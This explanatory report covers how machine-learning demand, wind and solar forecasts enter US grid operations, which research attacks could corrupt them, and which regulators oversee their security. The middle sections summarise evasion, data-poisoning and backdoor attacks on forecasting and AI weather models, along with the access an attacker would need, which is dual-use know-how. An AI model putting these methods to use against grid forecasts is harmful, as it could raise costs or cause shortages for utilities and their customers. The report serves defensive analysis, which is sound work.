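# Who Secures Machine-Learning Forecasts in Power Grid Operations: Regulators, Utilities and Vendors

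## How do forecasts enter grid operations, and who supplies them?

Power grid operators forecast electricity demand and the output of wind and solar plants to decide which other power plants to run. Generation and demand have to stay equal from moment to moment. When they don't, the frequency of the alternating current moves away from its set value (60 hertz in North America), and a large enough deviation makes plants disconnect and can black out a region. Many plants need hours to start, so operators have to schedule them using forecasts. Increasingly, those forecasts come from machine-learning models, which are fitted to past data by computer. Some operators build these models themselves, while others buy the models, or only their output, from outside firms. Anyone able to tamper with a model or its data could push an operator toward a bad decision, so it matters who is responsible for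 securing them.

A balancing authority is the company responsible for keeping the grid in a given area in balance. Its main rule comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. According to Smith and Kimmel (2026) in *System Operations Report*, a balancing authority must track its area control error, a running measure of how far the area is out of balance, and must not leave that error beyond a set limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes.

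In much of North America, the balancing authority is also a regional grid operator, which runs the transmission network and the wholesale power market for many utilities. Three of these operators publish enough about their forecasting for outsiders to follow it closely. PJM Interconnection covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) covers parts of 15 states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the Texas load and owns no power plants or wires. Where there is no regional operator, a single large utility often does the balancing itself.

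### One operating day

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, must forecast load (electricity demand) for each of the next 168 hours and update that forecast every hour, under its protocols (version of August 1, 2026). It also forecasts the output of each wind and solar plant over the same week. Subtracting that output from load gives the net load, which other sources such as gas, coal and nuclear plants, batteries and imports have to supply.

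Net load is harder to forecast than load. Khan (2025), an ERCOT engineer, breaks its uncertainty into separate load, solar and wind components, and the weather-driven ones can dominate. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026), a short public bulletin, rates the risk two days ahead. For the peak hours of June 12, 2026, it rated the risk of under-forecasting as low for load but high for net load, with wind high and solar medium. A high rating for net load means a possible error above 4,000 megawatts (MW). One megawatt serves about 250 Texas homes at peak hours, according to Butler (2026) in *ERCOT Operations*.

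The forecasts then go into unit commitment, the decision about which plants to start and when. ERCOT runs a unit commitment study a day ahead and repeats it every hour, and its staff may adjust the load forecast using their own judgment before it enters the study. PJM uses its load forecast more narrowly, for day-ahead unit commitment and to decide whether owners may take plants and lines out of service for maintenance (PJM, 2023). Its day-ahead market clears on the amounts that buyers bid for and does not use PJM's forecast.

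Every grid operator holds reserves beyond the capacity in the forecast. These are plants, batteries or customers that can raise supply or cut demand at short notice. ERCOT keeps one reserve that responds within 10 minutes and another that starts within 30, and it sizes both partly from its past net load forecast errors (Mago, 2023, *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT*). MISO adjusts some of its reserves daily. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) describes a model that labels each hour's uncertainty low, medium or high. On March 16, 2026, it rated the peak hour medium but nine other hours high, so the all-hours method that MISO is adopting classed the whole day as high. MISO has acknowledged that the model, a machine-learning risk predictor, needed improvement after six missed calls (RTO Insider, *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025*). Operators can therefore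 depend on machine learning both for the forecast and for setting the reserves that cover its errors.

On Wednesday itself, the forecasts cover only the next few hours. ERCOT forecasts load for the next two hours in five-minute steps, with matching forecasts for wind and solar. PJM's five-minute forecast covers the next six hours. PJM draws a smooth curve from recent measured loads into its hourly forecast, so errors in the hourly forecast carry over. These forecasts feed economic dispatch, the software that sets each plant's output every few minutes at the lowest cost the transmission lines allow. When ERCOT expects solar output to fall, it raises the dispatch target early so that other plants are already increasing their output. *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* (Mago, 2021) compared this approach with assuming that solar output would hold steady. Over three weeks in June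 2021, the average error was 60 MW per five-minute step with the forecast and 85 MW without it. Between dispatch runs, ERCOT uses fast-moving reserves to correct the remaining error every four seconds.

### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose a balancing authority forecasts a net load of 20,000 MW for 6 p.m. tomorrow and holds 1,000 MW of reserves on top. For scale, Smith and Kimmel found that PJM's day-ahead load forecast in June 2026 missed by an average of 1.63% over all hours and 2.09% at the daily peak.

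In the example, a 2% error is 400 MW. If net load is 20,400 MW, the reserves cover the difference and 600 MW remain. The operator starts another plant or two to refill the reserve, and customers notice nothing. If the forecast is instead 400 MW too high, the operator pays to run plants it does not need.

Suppose the forecast is instead 1,200 MW too low, an error of 6%. PJM's forecast for the peak hour fell 6.00% short on one day in June 2026, though that figure is for load and so is only roughly comparable to net load. In the example, net load reaches 21,200 MW against 21,000 MW of supply and reserves, which leaves the operator 200 MW short with nothing left in case a plant fails. The operator needs 200 MW to close the gap and 1,200 MW in total to get back to a normal position.

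The severity of the error depends mostly on when the operator discovers it. If the noon update shows 21,200 MW, the operator has six hours to start slower plants or arrange imports, and the main consequence is added expense. If every update repeats the mistake until 5:30, the operator has time only for quick measures. It can buy emergency power from neighbors, run generators above their normal limits, and call on customers who have agreed, usually for payment, to cut their use. It would take these steps well before reserves ran out. ERCOT, whose peak demand is about four times the net load in the example, may call on its contracted emergency customers once the capacity that can respond immediately to a sudden loss of generation falls below 3,000 MW. Butler adds that ERCOT is preparing a voluntary program for large customers with a trigger of 3,100 MW. The last step is to impose rotating outages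 on customers who never agreed to be cut off.

MISO took some of these steps in January 2026. During Winter Storm Fern, it faced forecasting errors, unavailable plants and low wind output, and on January 24 it declared two emergency events. These gave it access to generators' emergency ranges, customer curtailments and emergency purchases, according to MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026). PJM had the opposite problem in that month's winter storm. Its officials said they had overestimated load, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* news page.

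A single 1,200 MW error therefore uses the margin that the operator keeps for other failures, but it does not black out a well-run grid. On June 2, 2026, PJM had a brief shortage when a generating unit tripped while exports were rising steeply. On June 29 it had five more intervals of shortage, in part because solar output fell faster than steam plants could ramp up. A large forecast error on either evening would have added to the strain.

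### What goes into a forecast

A load model is trained on past demand and weather, and it needs a forecast of tomorrow's weather to predict tomorrow's demand. Wind and solar models also need data on each plant's capabilities. Most of this information comes from outside the grid operator.

| Input | Who supplies it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Metered load | Utilities' meters and the operator's own measurements | Training data, and the starting point for short forecasts |
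| Plant telemetry | Wind and solar plant owners, partly through the firms that schedule their output | Current output, local weather readings, equipment status |
| Outage schedules | Plant owners | Capacity that will be missing |
| Weather forecasts | Mostly commercial weather firms, with some public data | Temperature, wind, cloud, humidity |
| Calendar data | The operator's own staff | Weekdays, holidays, clock changes |

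Weather is the most important input to load forecasts. In the year to July 2022, a change of one degree Fahrenheit on the hottest days moved PJM's load by roughly 2,600 MW. PJM buys forecasts from three weather vendors and averages them, giving more weight to whichever has performed better. Smith and Kimmel attribute all eight of PJM's large peak-hour misses in June 2026 to weather that differed from the forecast: hotter or cooler air, thinner cloud over the Ohio Valley, and thunderstorms that occurred at a different place or time than predicted. Using three vendors reduces the harm from one bad feed, but all three can still miss the same storm.

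Plant data matter most in unusual conditions. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, wind plant owners told ERCOT, the grid operator, about turbines disabled by ice. ERCOT passed these reports to its forecast vendors, who used them to correct their icing forecasts and sent back the revised versions. This process works only if each party enters its data correctly.

Some errors in the input data for dispatch software can also go undetected for more than six months, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). ERCOT traced most of the odd prices it analyzed in its real-time market to erroneous input data. These were ordinary mistakes in dispatch data generally, of which forecasts are only one part.

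Even error-free training data become outdated. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, note that weekday peak load in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions changed how people used power. A model trained on earlier years had no example of this change. Operators retrain their models for this reason, and each time they do, recent data shape the model again.

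### MISO, PJM and ERCOT in practice

A November 2024 NERC white paper describes the machine learning in use at MISO and PJM. MISO used linear regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs, for its five-minute forecasts. It used neural networks, layered models that can fit more complex relationships, for its seven-day forecasts. This makes sense because demand five minutes from now is much like demand now, while demand several days ahead depends on how weather, weekday and season combine.

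MISO uses forecasts of wind and solar output from outside vendors. Campbell describes a tool on MISO's premises that checks how well these forecasts perform. When a forecast is missing, unstable or poor, the tool switches to another vendor's before the number reaches dispatch. In some cases this avoided about 350 MW of wind forecast error. The tool guards against visible failures, but Campbell does not claim that it would catch a wrong forecast that looks plausible.

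PJM runs several forecasting models side by side. Some are neural networks that weigh the weather in different ways, and others search the archive for past days that resemble the coming one. Two more blend forecasts, with "Mix" combining PJM's own and "Ensemble" using those from vendors. Dispatchers adjust the resulting forecast throughout their shifts, and PJM calls their input "key". Walter and colleagues report that PJM staff also tested a machine-learning forecast of power exchanges with neighboring grids. It did very well on some connections, but no one had time to maintain it, and PJM ended the project before it reached production.

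ERCOT has bought wind forecasts from two vendors since 2017, and by 2023 it paid most of its forecast vendors according to performance. Its payment formula for wind emphasizes the hours that matter most for reliability, such as those in which wind output drops by more than 2,000 MW. For load, ERCOT has adopted a rule, not yet in effect, under which it will choose the model that best fits expected conditions for each hour. If the chosen forecast for a day's peak hour differs from the average of all the models by more than 2,000 MW or 4%, whichever is greater, ERCOT will have to publish its reasons. The rule is meant to make the market more transparent, but it would also make an outlying forecast easier to notice.

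ERCOT also builds its own models. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) presents one for large flexible customers, mainly cryptocurrency miners, who shut down when prices spike. ERCOT retrains it at the start of every day.

### Where the model runs

The same forecasting model can run in different places, and where it runs determines which staff and which company can access it. Four arrangements cover the practical cases.

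The model may run inside the energy management system, the software control-center staff use to monitor and control the grid in real time. ERCOT moved partway toward this in 2018, when it brought both vendors' wind forecasts into that system and let operators select the active one there, though the vendors still computed the forecasts.

The model may instead run on a separate server in the control center. Mago's 2021 account explains why an operator might prefer this. The supplier of ERCOT's energy management system had confirmed that the system's data design was never meant for tracking forecasts, and custom additions slowed upgrades. ERCOT planned a separate web-based platform for displaying and selecting forecasts, and by June 2023 the control room was using it. This is the nearest public example of such a setup, though again the move involved the handling of vendors' forecasts more than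 the models behind them.

A third possibility is the corporate network, where analysts and office staff work. ERCOT's machine-learning forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads are probably here. ERCOT put them in a web-based analysis tool open to staff across the company, and in June 2025 Butler still listed adding the large-load model to operations tools as a next step. Even without a direct link to the control room, people can read a model's output there and act on it.

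Finally, a vendor may run the model on its own or rented computers and send only the results. MISO gets its wind and solar forecasts from vendors this way. The forecasting company Amperon sells demand forecasts from short-term models that run every hour and retrain continuously, its chief executive told the trade publication Utility Dive. The model that produces a buyer's forecasts may therefore have changed since the previous hour.

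A forecast can pass through more than one of these places. MISO's wind forecast starts on a vendor's computers, passes through the checking tool on MISO's premises, and then goes to the dispatch software, which uses it to set the output of power plants owned by still other companies.

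## What can an attacker do to a forecasting system?

An attacker can corrupt a grid forecast's machine-learning model or its data, so that the forecast is wrong while everything appears to work. This requires some understanding of how forecasts respond to their inputs. An attacker can also carry out an ordinary break-in, through a stolen password or unpatched software, with an AI system doing part of the work. A break-in requires no knowledge of forecasting, and the same methods work against a hospital or a bank. The two attacks often occur together, because changing a forecast's inputs usually requires breaking into a system first.

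### Three ways to corrupt a forecast

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's inputs without changing the model itself. For example, if tomorrow's high in a city will be 95°F but the load model receives 91°F, it will underestimate air conditioning use and therefore electricity demand.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the model learns something false that it later applies to correct inputs.

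An attacker can also tamper with a model before the buyer installs it. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder on the supplier's computers, can train a model that forecasts accurately until a chosen pattern appears in its inputs, and then produces a forecast the attacker picked in advance. Researchers call the pattern a trigger and the hidden behavior a backdoor. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so these categories of attack overlap.

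Researchers usually state evasion as an optimization problem. Write x for the inputs, f(x) for the forecast and δ for the attacker's change to the inputs. The attacker then wants to

maximize |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the attacker looks for the change to the input data, no larger than ε, that moves the forecast furthest. The bound ε is the largest change the operator would fail to notice, such as 1°F on any one temperature. The calculation is nearly the same as the one used to train a model, except that it adjusts the data instead of the model and increases the error instead of reducing it.

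Calculated changes to a forecast's inputs usually do more harm than random errors of the same size. Random errors push the forecast both up and down, so they partly cancel, while an attacker can shift every input in the harmful direction. To find those directions, the attacker needs to know how the forecast changes when each input changes. An attacker with a copy of the model (white-box access) can compute this directly.

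An attacker without a copy of the model (black-box access) can often still measure how sensitive the forecast is to an input. If the system answers queries, the attacker can submit an input slightly too high, then slightly too low, and compare the two forecasts. Enough repetitions reveal approximately what a copy of the model would have shown. An attacker who cannot send queries can train a substitute model on similar data and design the attack on that. The attack often works on the real model too, though nobody has fully explained why.

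### The Swiss experiments of 2019

Two papers from the University of Washington traced the effects of a false temperature through to a power shortage. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, used hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017, nominally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, and day-ahead weather forecasts for major Swiss cities. They trained three neural networks on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. On unaltered data, the models' average error was 1.5% to 1.7%.

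The simulated attacker could change only the temperature forecasts and did not know the models' internal settings. One version of the attack relied on queries, and the other used historical data to build a substitute model.

Changing temperatures by at most 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours. With a limit of 5°F, errors exceeded 1,200 MW. With a limit of 4°F, the average error of the three models rose to between 9% and 13%. Calculating the false temperatures took less than a second on a laptop.

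The 1°F and 5°F figures come from the substitute-model attack. That test favored the attacker because the substitute was trained on exactly the same data as its target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training it on less or different data could weaken the attack. But in their follow-up paper, they report the same two figures for an attacker who used only queries.

The researchers then fed the false forecasts into a simulated power system. When the attacker pushed the forecast up, the operator started plants it did not need. Small temperature changes added little beyond start-up costs. Larger ones sometimes produced an entirely different schedule, and on some days the extra cost was four to five times the cost of a normal hour (about $72,000), or roughly $290,000 to $360,000 on top of about $1.7 million for a normal day.

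Pushing the forecast down was more dangerous because the operator then scheduled too few plants. Over ten weeks of test data, with a 4°F limit, the simulated operator had to cut off some customers on 27% of days under the substitute-model attack and on 31% under the query attack. On 86% to 90% of days, the scheduled plants could not change their output as fast as demand required.

The simulation makes shortages look more likely than on a real grid. It had seven generators, reserves of 3% and no transmission limits, and it scheduled the plants once, a day ahead. If they could not meet the next day's demand, it cut off load. A real operator would have several chances to correct the schedule before a shortage. So the 27% and 31% measure how often the tampered schedule was inadequate, and customers on a real grid would lose power on a smaller share of days.

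In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise on two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 connection points (buses). Both had capacity of more than 1.5 times the yearly peak, and neither had to cut off load without tampering. On the smaller grid, an attacker who knew the network's layout and could change temperature data by 5°F caused shortages on more than 100 of 122 test days. Tampering with the forecast for a single location was enough on over 40 of those days. An attacker who picked locations at random had to target more of them to do the same damage. For the larger grid, the paper shows only one example day, on which false forecasts at a few locations led the operator to switch off several generators it needed. Some lines overloaded and some customers lost power.

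### Newer attacks on load, wind and solar forecasts

Forecast errors matter more when a grid has little slack, as it does just after a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates a local distribution network of 123 buses restarting as four separate microgrids. The restart plan uses neural-network load forecasts built from the previous 72 hours of data. The simulated attack finds the few weather entries to which the forecast is most sensitive and changes only those. With ten altered entries, it increased the forecast error 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as a standard attack did.

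Altering four entries was enough to make the plan fail for one microgrid, leaving 81% of the load without power. The plan failed for two others after six and eight altered entries, leaving 22% and about 1% of the load without power. The fourth microgrid restarted normally.

The worst failure came from a forecast error of less than 1%. True load was 2,844 kilowatts against a forecast of 2,822, and the units holding that microgrid's frequency steady could not raise their output fast enough to cover the difference. One stage earlier, when those units had more room to increase output, the same microgrid had absorbed an error of almost the same size. The damage therefore depends on both the size of the error and the spare capacity available when it occurs.

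Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, tested attacks on large pretrained models, a newer kind of load forecaster that can forecast a new series with little or no local training. One of their attacks uses only queries to the model. They scored each altered forecast by its distance from the unaltered one, on a scale where a flat line at the average would score 1. A score near 1 means that the forecast has lost most of its useful information. On two of their three datasets, the query attack moved one model's forecast by 0.52 and 0.66 and another's by 0.83 and 1.19.

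In the same results, the attack distorted the inputs heavily, with scores of about 2.4 and 2.5 on that scale. These changes are much larger than the 1°F changes in the Swiss work, and a person looking at a chart of the data might well notice them. Software might still miss them, since the anomaly detection built into a commercial forecaster performed poorly on these attacks.

The effect of an attack also depends on what the model forecasts. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested attacks designed to evade a detector, using data from outside the power sector. The attacks raised the average error almost sixfold for San Francisco traffic, but by only 14% for river flow and by less than 1% for US births. Results for Swiss demand may therefore be a poor guide to attacks on another region's load forecasts, and an even poorer guide to attacks on its wind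 forecasts.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) compared models for individual wind farms with one that forecasts output for all of Germany from maps of wind speed. The national model was much more vulnerable. Against attacks that tried to push its forecast into a chosen range, it scored 0.10 or less on a scale from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), and the altered maps looked mostly inconspicuous. An attacker can alter far more numbers in a map than in one wind farm's record, which may explain the difference.

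*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) reviews several studies of wind and solar forecasts. In one, manipulated forecasts caused high economic losses and potential grid instability. In another, wind models were easiest to mislead when the wind was strong, which is when operators rely on the most wind power.

Their own experiment is more reassuring. They attacked a model that predicts German electricity prices from forecasts of load, wind and solar output, and measured the cost to a factory that shifts production toward cheap hours. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the price model but kept the tampering hard to spot by limiting its size and removing any solar output it added at night. Under those limits, the factory kept about 90% of its savings from flexible scheduling.

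The direction of the tampering mattered more than its size. Kortmann and Cramer conclude that researchers should design attacks around the victim's decision as well as the forecast, so a more specialized attacker might take more than 10%. A factory can also tolerate a bad schedule more easily than a grid operator can, because its losses are only financial.

### Attacks on AI weather models

Public weather agencies have begun using AI models in their forecasting. Commercial weather firms can draw on public forecasts and observations, so an attack on a weather model could affect the forecasts a grid operator gets from its supplier.

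In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that had outperformed the best conventional system of its type. GenCast starts from a worldwide grid of current temperatures, winds and other readings. The attack adds small errors to that grid to produce a false forecast of extreme weather at a chosen place two days later. They tested it on 100 randomly selected cities. They kept the added errors to 0.25% of the normal uncertainty in the starting data, which they consider less than an attacker could add by controlling a single weather satellite.

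At that limit, the attack raised forecast wind speeds by an average of 30.7 meters per second over 12 hours, about the strength of a weak hurricane. It raised forecast temperatures by 24.6°C. About a third of the permitted noise was enough to create a false temperature or wind extreme. The attack could also hide real events. In a rerun of the 2005 forecast for Hurricane Katrina, it moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. An idealized statistical test, which assumed that the defender knew the normal noise exactly, caught at most about 3% of the attacks.

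Any grid operator would question a forecast that was 24.6°C too high. An error of one or two degrees is more worrying because it would look like an ordinary miss. On the hottest days, PJM's load is so sensitive to temperature that even an unoptimized, believable temperature error could cause a large error in the load forecast.

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, another AI weather model, and made its 24-hour forecast resemble conditions expected 120 hours ahead. They say a meteorologist could easily detect this crude version from the starting data. They then changed only one variable, such as temperature, in one region, and smoothed the edges so that no obvious patch appeared on the map. This still changed the forecast substantially inside the target region. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) developed another localized attack that keeps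 the altered weather data close to the original.

Imgrund et al. and Arif et al. both assume that the attacker has a full copy of the model. That is realistic for now, because developers publish many of the leading weather models. Attacking a secret model by querying it would be too slow to be practical. An operational system that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days to answer 1,000 queries, the low end of what such attacks need.

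The GenCast attack also changes the finished weather grid that the forecast starts from. A real attacker would control only some of the raw observations used to build that grid, and would have to keep tampering as new forecasts replaced old ones.

### Corrupted training data and backdoors

The simplest poisoning attack needs no knowledge of machine learning. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes raising a random share of past load values, each by some percentage. A model fitted to those records overestimates demand. The paper uses standard linear regression, so operators with older, simpler models face this problem too.

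Crude poisoning of this kind leaves evidence because forecasts that are too high day after day show up in the error statistics operators already keep. A backdoor leaves much less evidence. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who sends data and a model design to an outside firm for training, unaware that an attacker controls the firm. Poisoning as little as 1% of the training samples was enough to plant a working backdoor. The model's average error on normal inputs changed by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested only its accuracy would have had no reason to reject it.

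When the trigger appears, the model's forecast follows the attacker's chosen pattern for up to 720 time steps, or 30 days at hourly steps. Earlier attacks of this type reached 12 steps. The attacker needs access during training to plant the backdoor, and again when the model is in use to put the trigger into the live inputs, for example by tampering with a few meters or a data feed.

The attacker can be someone other than the firm that trains the model. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) assumes an attacker who can edit the training data but knows nothing about the model that will be trained on it. This could be an intruder in an operator's archive of past load and weather, or a company that sells historical data.

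Chen, Xie and colleagues (*Mind the Intention*, 2026) applied backdoors to forecasts of small local sources, such as rooftop solar, that a distribution utility uses to run its network. Their attack, GridTroj, first identifies which hours and which forecast values would disrupt the utility's decisions most. It takes its false forecasts from real episodes in the historical data, so they look physically plausible. Across three simulated tasks, it disrupted operations more than earlier backdoors did, including one designed only to reproduce a fixed false pattern. This supports Kortmann and Cramer's point that forecast error is a poor measure of the harm an attacker could do.

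### What would an attacker need in practice?

Getting access is usually harder than calculating the attack. Several of these research teams have published their code, and the Swiss attack ran on a laptop. Access depends partly on where the model runs.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| False weather inputs | A weather supplier, or the connection that delivers its data | Any operator that depends on one feed |
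| False plant or meter readings | Plant owners' equipment, or the firms that relay their data | Any operator, wherever the model runs |
| Learning the model through queries | A service that accepts inputs chosen by the user | Vendor-run forecasts |
| Poisoned training data | The archive of past load and weather, or the feeds that fill it | Models on a corporate network or at a vendor |
| Backdoored model | The firm that trains the model, and later its live inputs | Purchased models |

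An attacker can falsify weather data without entering the operator's network, so even a well-protected model inside the energy management system may receive a false temperature. Chao and colleagues explain that most researchers attack weather inputs because, unlike the grid's own measurements, these data often come from third parties over external connections.

Querying the model is a less certain route. The 2019 papers suggest that commercial forecasting services, such as those of SAS and Itron, might give an attacker the necessary access. A service that only sends out finished forecasts would not, because the attacker could not choose the inputs. An attacker does not need queries if the operator uses a published model, since anyone can download a copy and study it. The attacker's results become less exact if the operator retrains its copy on its own data.

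Frequent retraining makes measurements of an older model less useful to an attacker, but it also gives poisoned data more chances to get in. Even the accidental errors in ERCOT's dispatch inputs, which nobody was trying to hide, could go unnoticed for months.

Dispatchers and forecasting staff would probably catch the cruder attacks. A forecaster who sees 90°F from one supplier and 85°F from the others will ask why. But the forecaster would not question a gap of 1°F, which was enough to move the Swiss forecast by 500 MW.

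Buying weather forecasts from several vendors protects a load forecast better than running several load models on the same weather data, because models given the same false temperature will tend to err in the same direction. If PJM gave its three weather vendors equal weight, an attacker who controlled one of them would have to falsify its temperature by 3°F to move the average by 1°F, and the false feed would then stand out from the other two. Even separate vendors share a weakness if their forecasts start from the same public weather model or the same satellite data.

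An attacker who falsified only the next day's temperature would also lose influence as that day went on, because shorter-term forecasts, which rely more on measured load, would replace the day-ahead one. To keep a 1,200 MW error hidden until it exhausted the reserves in the earlier 20,000 MW example, the attacker would probably have to falsify the measured load as well, and keep doing so through every update.

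The experiments show that forecasting models can be very sensitive to small, well-chosen changes, but they give much weaker evidence that someone could cause a blackout this way. All of them are simulations, and the ones that model an attack all the way to a shortage leave out most of what a control room would do in response. Extra costs and smaller reserves are more plausible. A shortage becomes a real possibility if the attack coincides with a heat wave, a winter storm or the sudden loss of a large plant.

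### Has anyone attacked a real grid forecast?

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* mentions the closest reported case, a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts, but does not name the company. It also does not report whether the attackers changed any forecasts or were after something else, such as customer data or a ransom, so the case shows only that such companies are targets.

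Attackers have also broken into weather services. Arif and colleagues report that in September 2014 four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were compromised, and satellite image feeds stopped for a time. Missing data are less dangerous than false data because an operator can see the gap and switch to another source.

The documented attacks on power grids targeted power companies and their equipment more directly. Hackers struck three Ukrainian power companies in 2015, and a year later the Industroyer malware caused a blackout by sending commands to grid equipment. According to Shi and colleagues, US agencies have also warned that state-sponsored hackers are exploiting industrial controllers at energy and water facilities. None of these accounts describes anyone altering a forecast to mislead a grid operator.

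A lack of known cases is only weak evidence that forecast tampering has never happened. Forecasts are wrong every day for ordinary reasons, most often the weather. A tampered forecast would look much the same, and an operator would have little reason to investigate unless the errors formed a pattern. On the other hand, an intruder who can already switch equipment off has a faster way to cause a blackout. Forecast tampering would suit someone with different aims, such as profiting in the power market or raising costs without being noticed.

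### Break-ins with AI help

The evidence that attackers use AI for ordinary break-ins is much firmer. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The center found that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but were otherwise nothing new. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

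Newsweek (December 2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* that the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Critical infrastructure includes electricity but also sectors such as water and transport, so the warning is not evidence of a campaign against forecasting.

Cheaper break-ins threaten a forecasting system mainly through its outside suppliers. An attacker who pays for skilled labor will concentrate on a few valuable targets, but if software does most of the searching for unpatched servers and testing of stolen passwords, smaller companies become worth attacking too. A grid forecast depends on many such companies, including weather firms, wind and solar plant owners, the companies that relay the plants' data, and forecasting vendors. An attacker who broke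 into any of them might be able to falsify the forecast's inputs without breaking into the grid operator's own systems.

A forecasting vendor is probably the most valuable of these targets. Its service must be reachable over the internet, and its computers may hold the model, the training data and the live inputs together. An intruder could poison the data, plant a backdoor or overwrite the finished forecast, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. A single break-in could also affect every operator that buys from that vendor.

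The operator's corporate network is the next most likely way in. Its staff receive email from outside, and language models are good at writing convincing false messages. Analysts may also keep forecasting models and years of training data on this network. AI helps less in attacking a model inside the control center, because an attacker usually has to get through at least one other network first. But it does make a long series of attempts easier, and the UK center says persistence has increased.

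## Which US bodies are responsible for securing grid forecasting?

No single US body is responsible for securing grid forecasts. The broadest duty comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act (Title 16 of the U.S. Code), which Congress added in 2005. It created mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, including cybersecurity standards. State regulators oversee local distribution networks, and firms that sell forecasts answer mainly to their customers. Separate market rules determine who must produce a forecast and who must supply the data for it.

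### From Congress to the grid operator

Section 215 gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) jurisdiction over all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, which the law defines as the transmission network, its control systems and the generation needed to keep it reliable. The law has FERC certify one outside organization to write and enforce reliability standards, and in 2006 FERC chose NERC, a private, not-for-profit corporation. NERC must be independent of the companies it regulates, although they have a say in choosing its directors and in its committees.

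NERC delegates much of the monitoring and enforcement to six Regional Entities. One of them, the Texas Reliability Entity, covers ERCOT's area.

Companies on NERC's compliance registry, called registered entities, must comply with its standards. According to Order No. 693 (FERC, 2007), NERC first identifies the companies that fall under its definition of the Bulk Electric System (BES), which includes larger generation and most transmission at 100 kilovolts and above. Each company then registers for the functions it performs, such as balancing authority, transmission operator or generator owner, and must meet every standard that applies to those functions. As of June 2025, about 1,673 US companies had to comply with NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards on cyber and physical security, according to Order No. 918 (FERC, 2026).

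FERC has said it will not penalize a company for breaking a standard before NERC has put it on notice through the registry. This spares small companies a surprise fine, but it means a plant can run for a time with little threat of enforcement if its owner registers late. FERC's auditors found several such cases in 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultant's summary of the auditors' October report, describes new plants in the category that includes solar, wind and batteries selling power before anyone had checked whether their computer systems fell under the CIP standards. Some owners had not registered at all, and one company ran above the size threshold for more than a year before registering.

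NERC can fine a registered entity after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. The fine takes effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC, which can change it or set it aside. FERC can also act without NERC, and can order a company to comply when it finds that a violation is about to happen. FERC staff have led CIP audits every year since fiscal year 2016, with NERC and regional staff taking part, according to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025).

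NERC's area also includes Canada and a small part of Mexico, but FERC has authority only in the United States. Canadian authorities handle enforcement in the Manitoba part of MISO's territory.

### How a standard is made, and how long that takes

NERC drafts a standard with teams from the industry, takes public comments and puts the draft to an industry vote. It then files the result with FERC. FERC may approve the standard if it finds it fair, reasonable and in the public interest. It must give weight to NERC's technical judgment, except on how the standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves any part, it must send the standard back to NERC because it cannot rewrite the text.

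FERC can, however, order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter. The two have disagreed about how far this power goes. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an Energy Bar Association article, describes a period in which FERC found that NERC was ignoring its directives or acting on them too slowly. Part of the difficulty was that the companies that would have to follow a new standard could reject it in the industry vote. In an order on rehearing, FERC said it wanted NERC to have some mechanism that guaranteed a response to each directive, and was not trying to dictate the content of standards. NERC could still propose a different solution if it would work equally well.

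FERC still uses this power often. In *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025), known as Order No. 912, it told NERC to write or modify standards on whether companies' plans for managing supplier risk are good enough. In Order No. 919, issued in March 2026, it approved 11 updated CIP standards and told NERC to write clear criteria for an exception that companies could otherwise have granted themselves.

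The process takes years. The CIP-003-11 standard, which FERC approved in Order No. 918, strengthens protection for the lowest-risk category of grid computer systems.

| Date | Step for CIP-003-11 |
|---|---|
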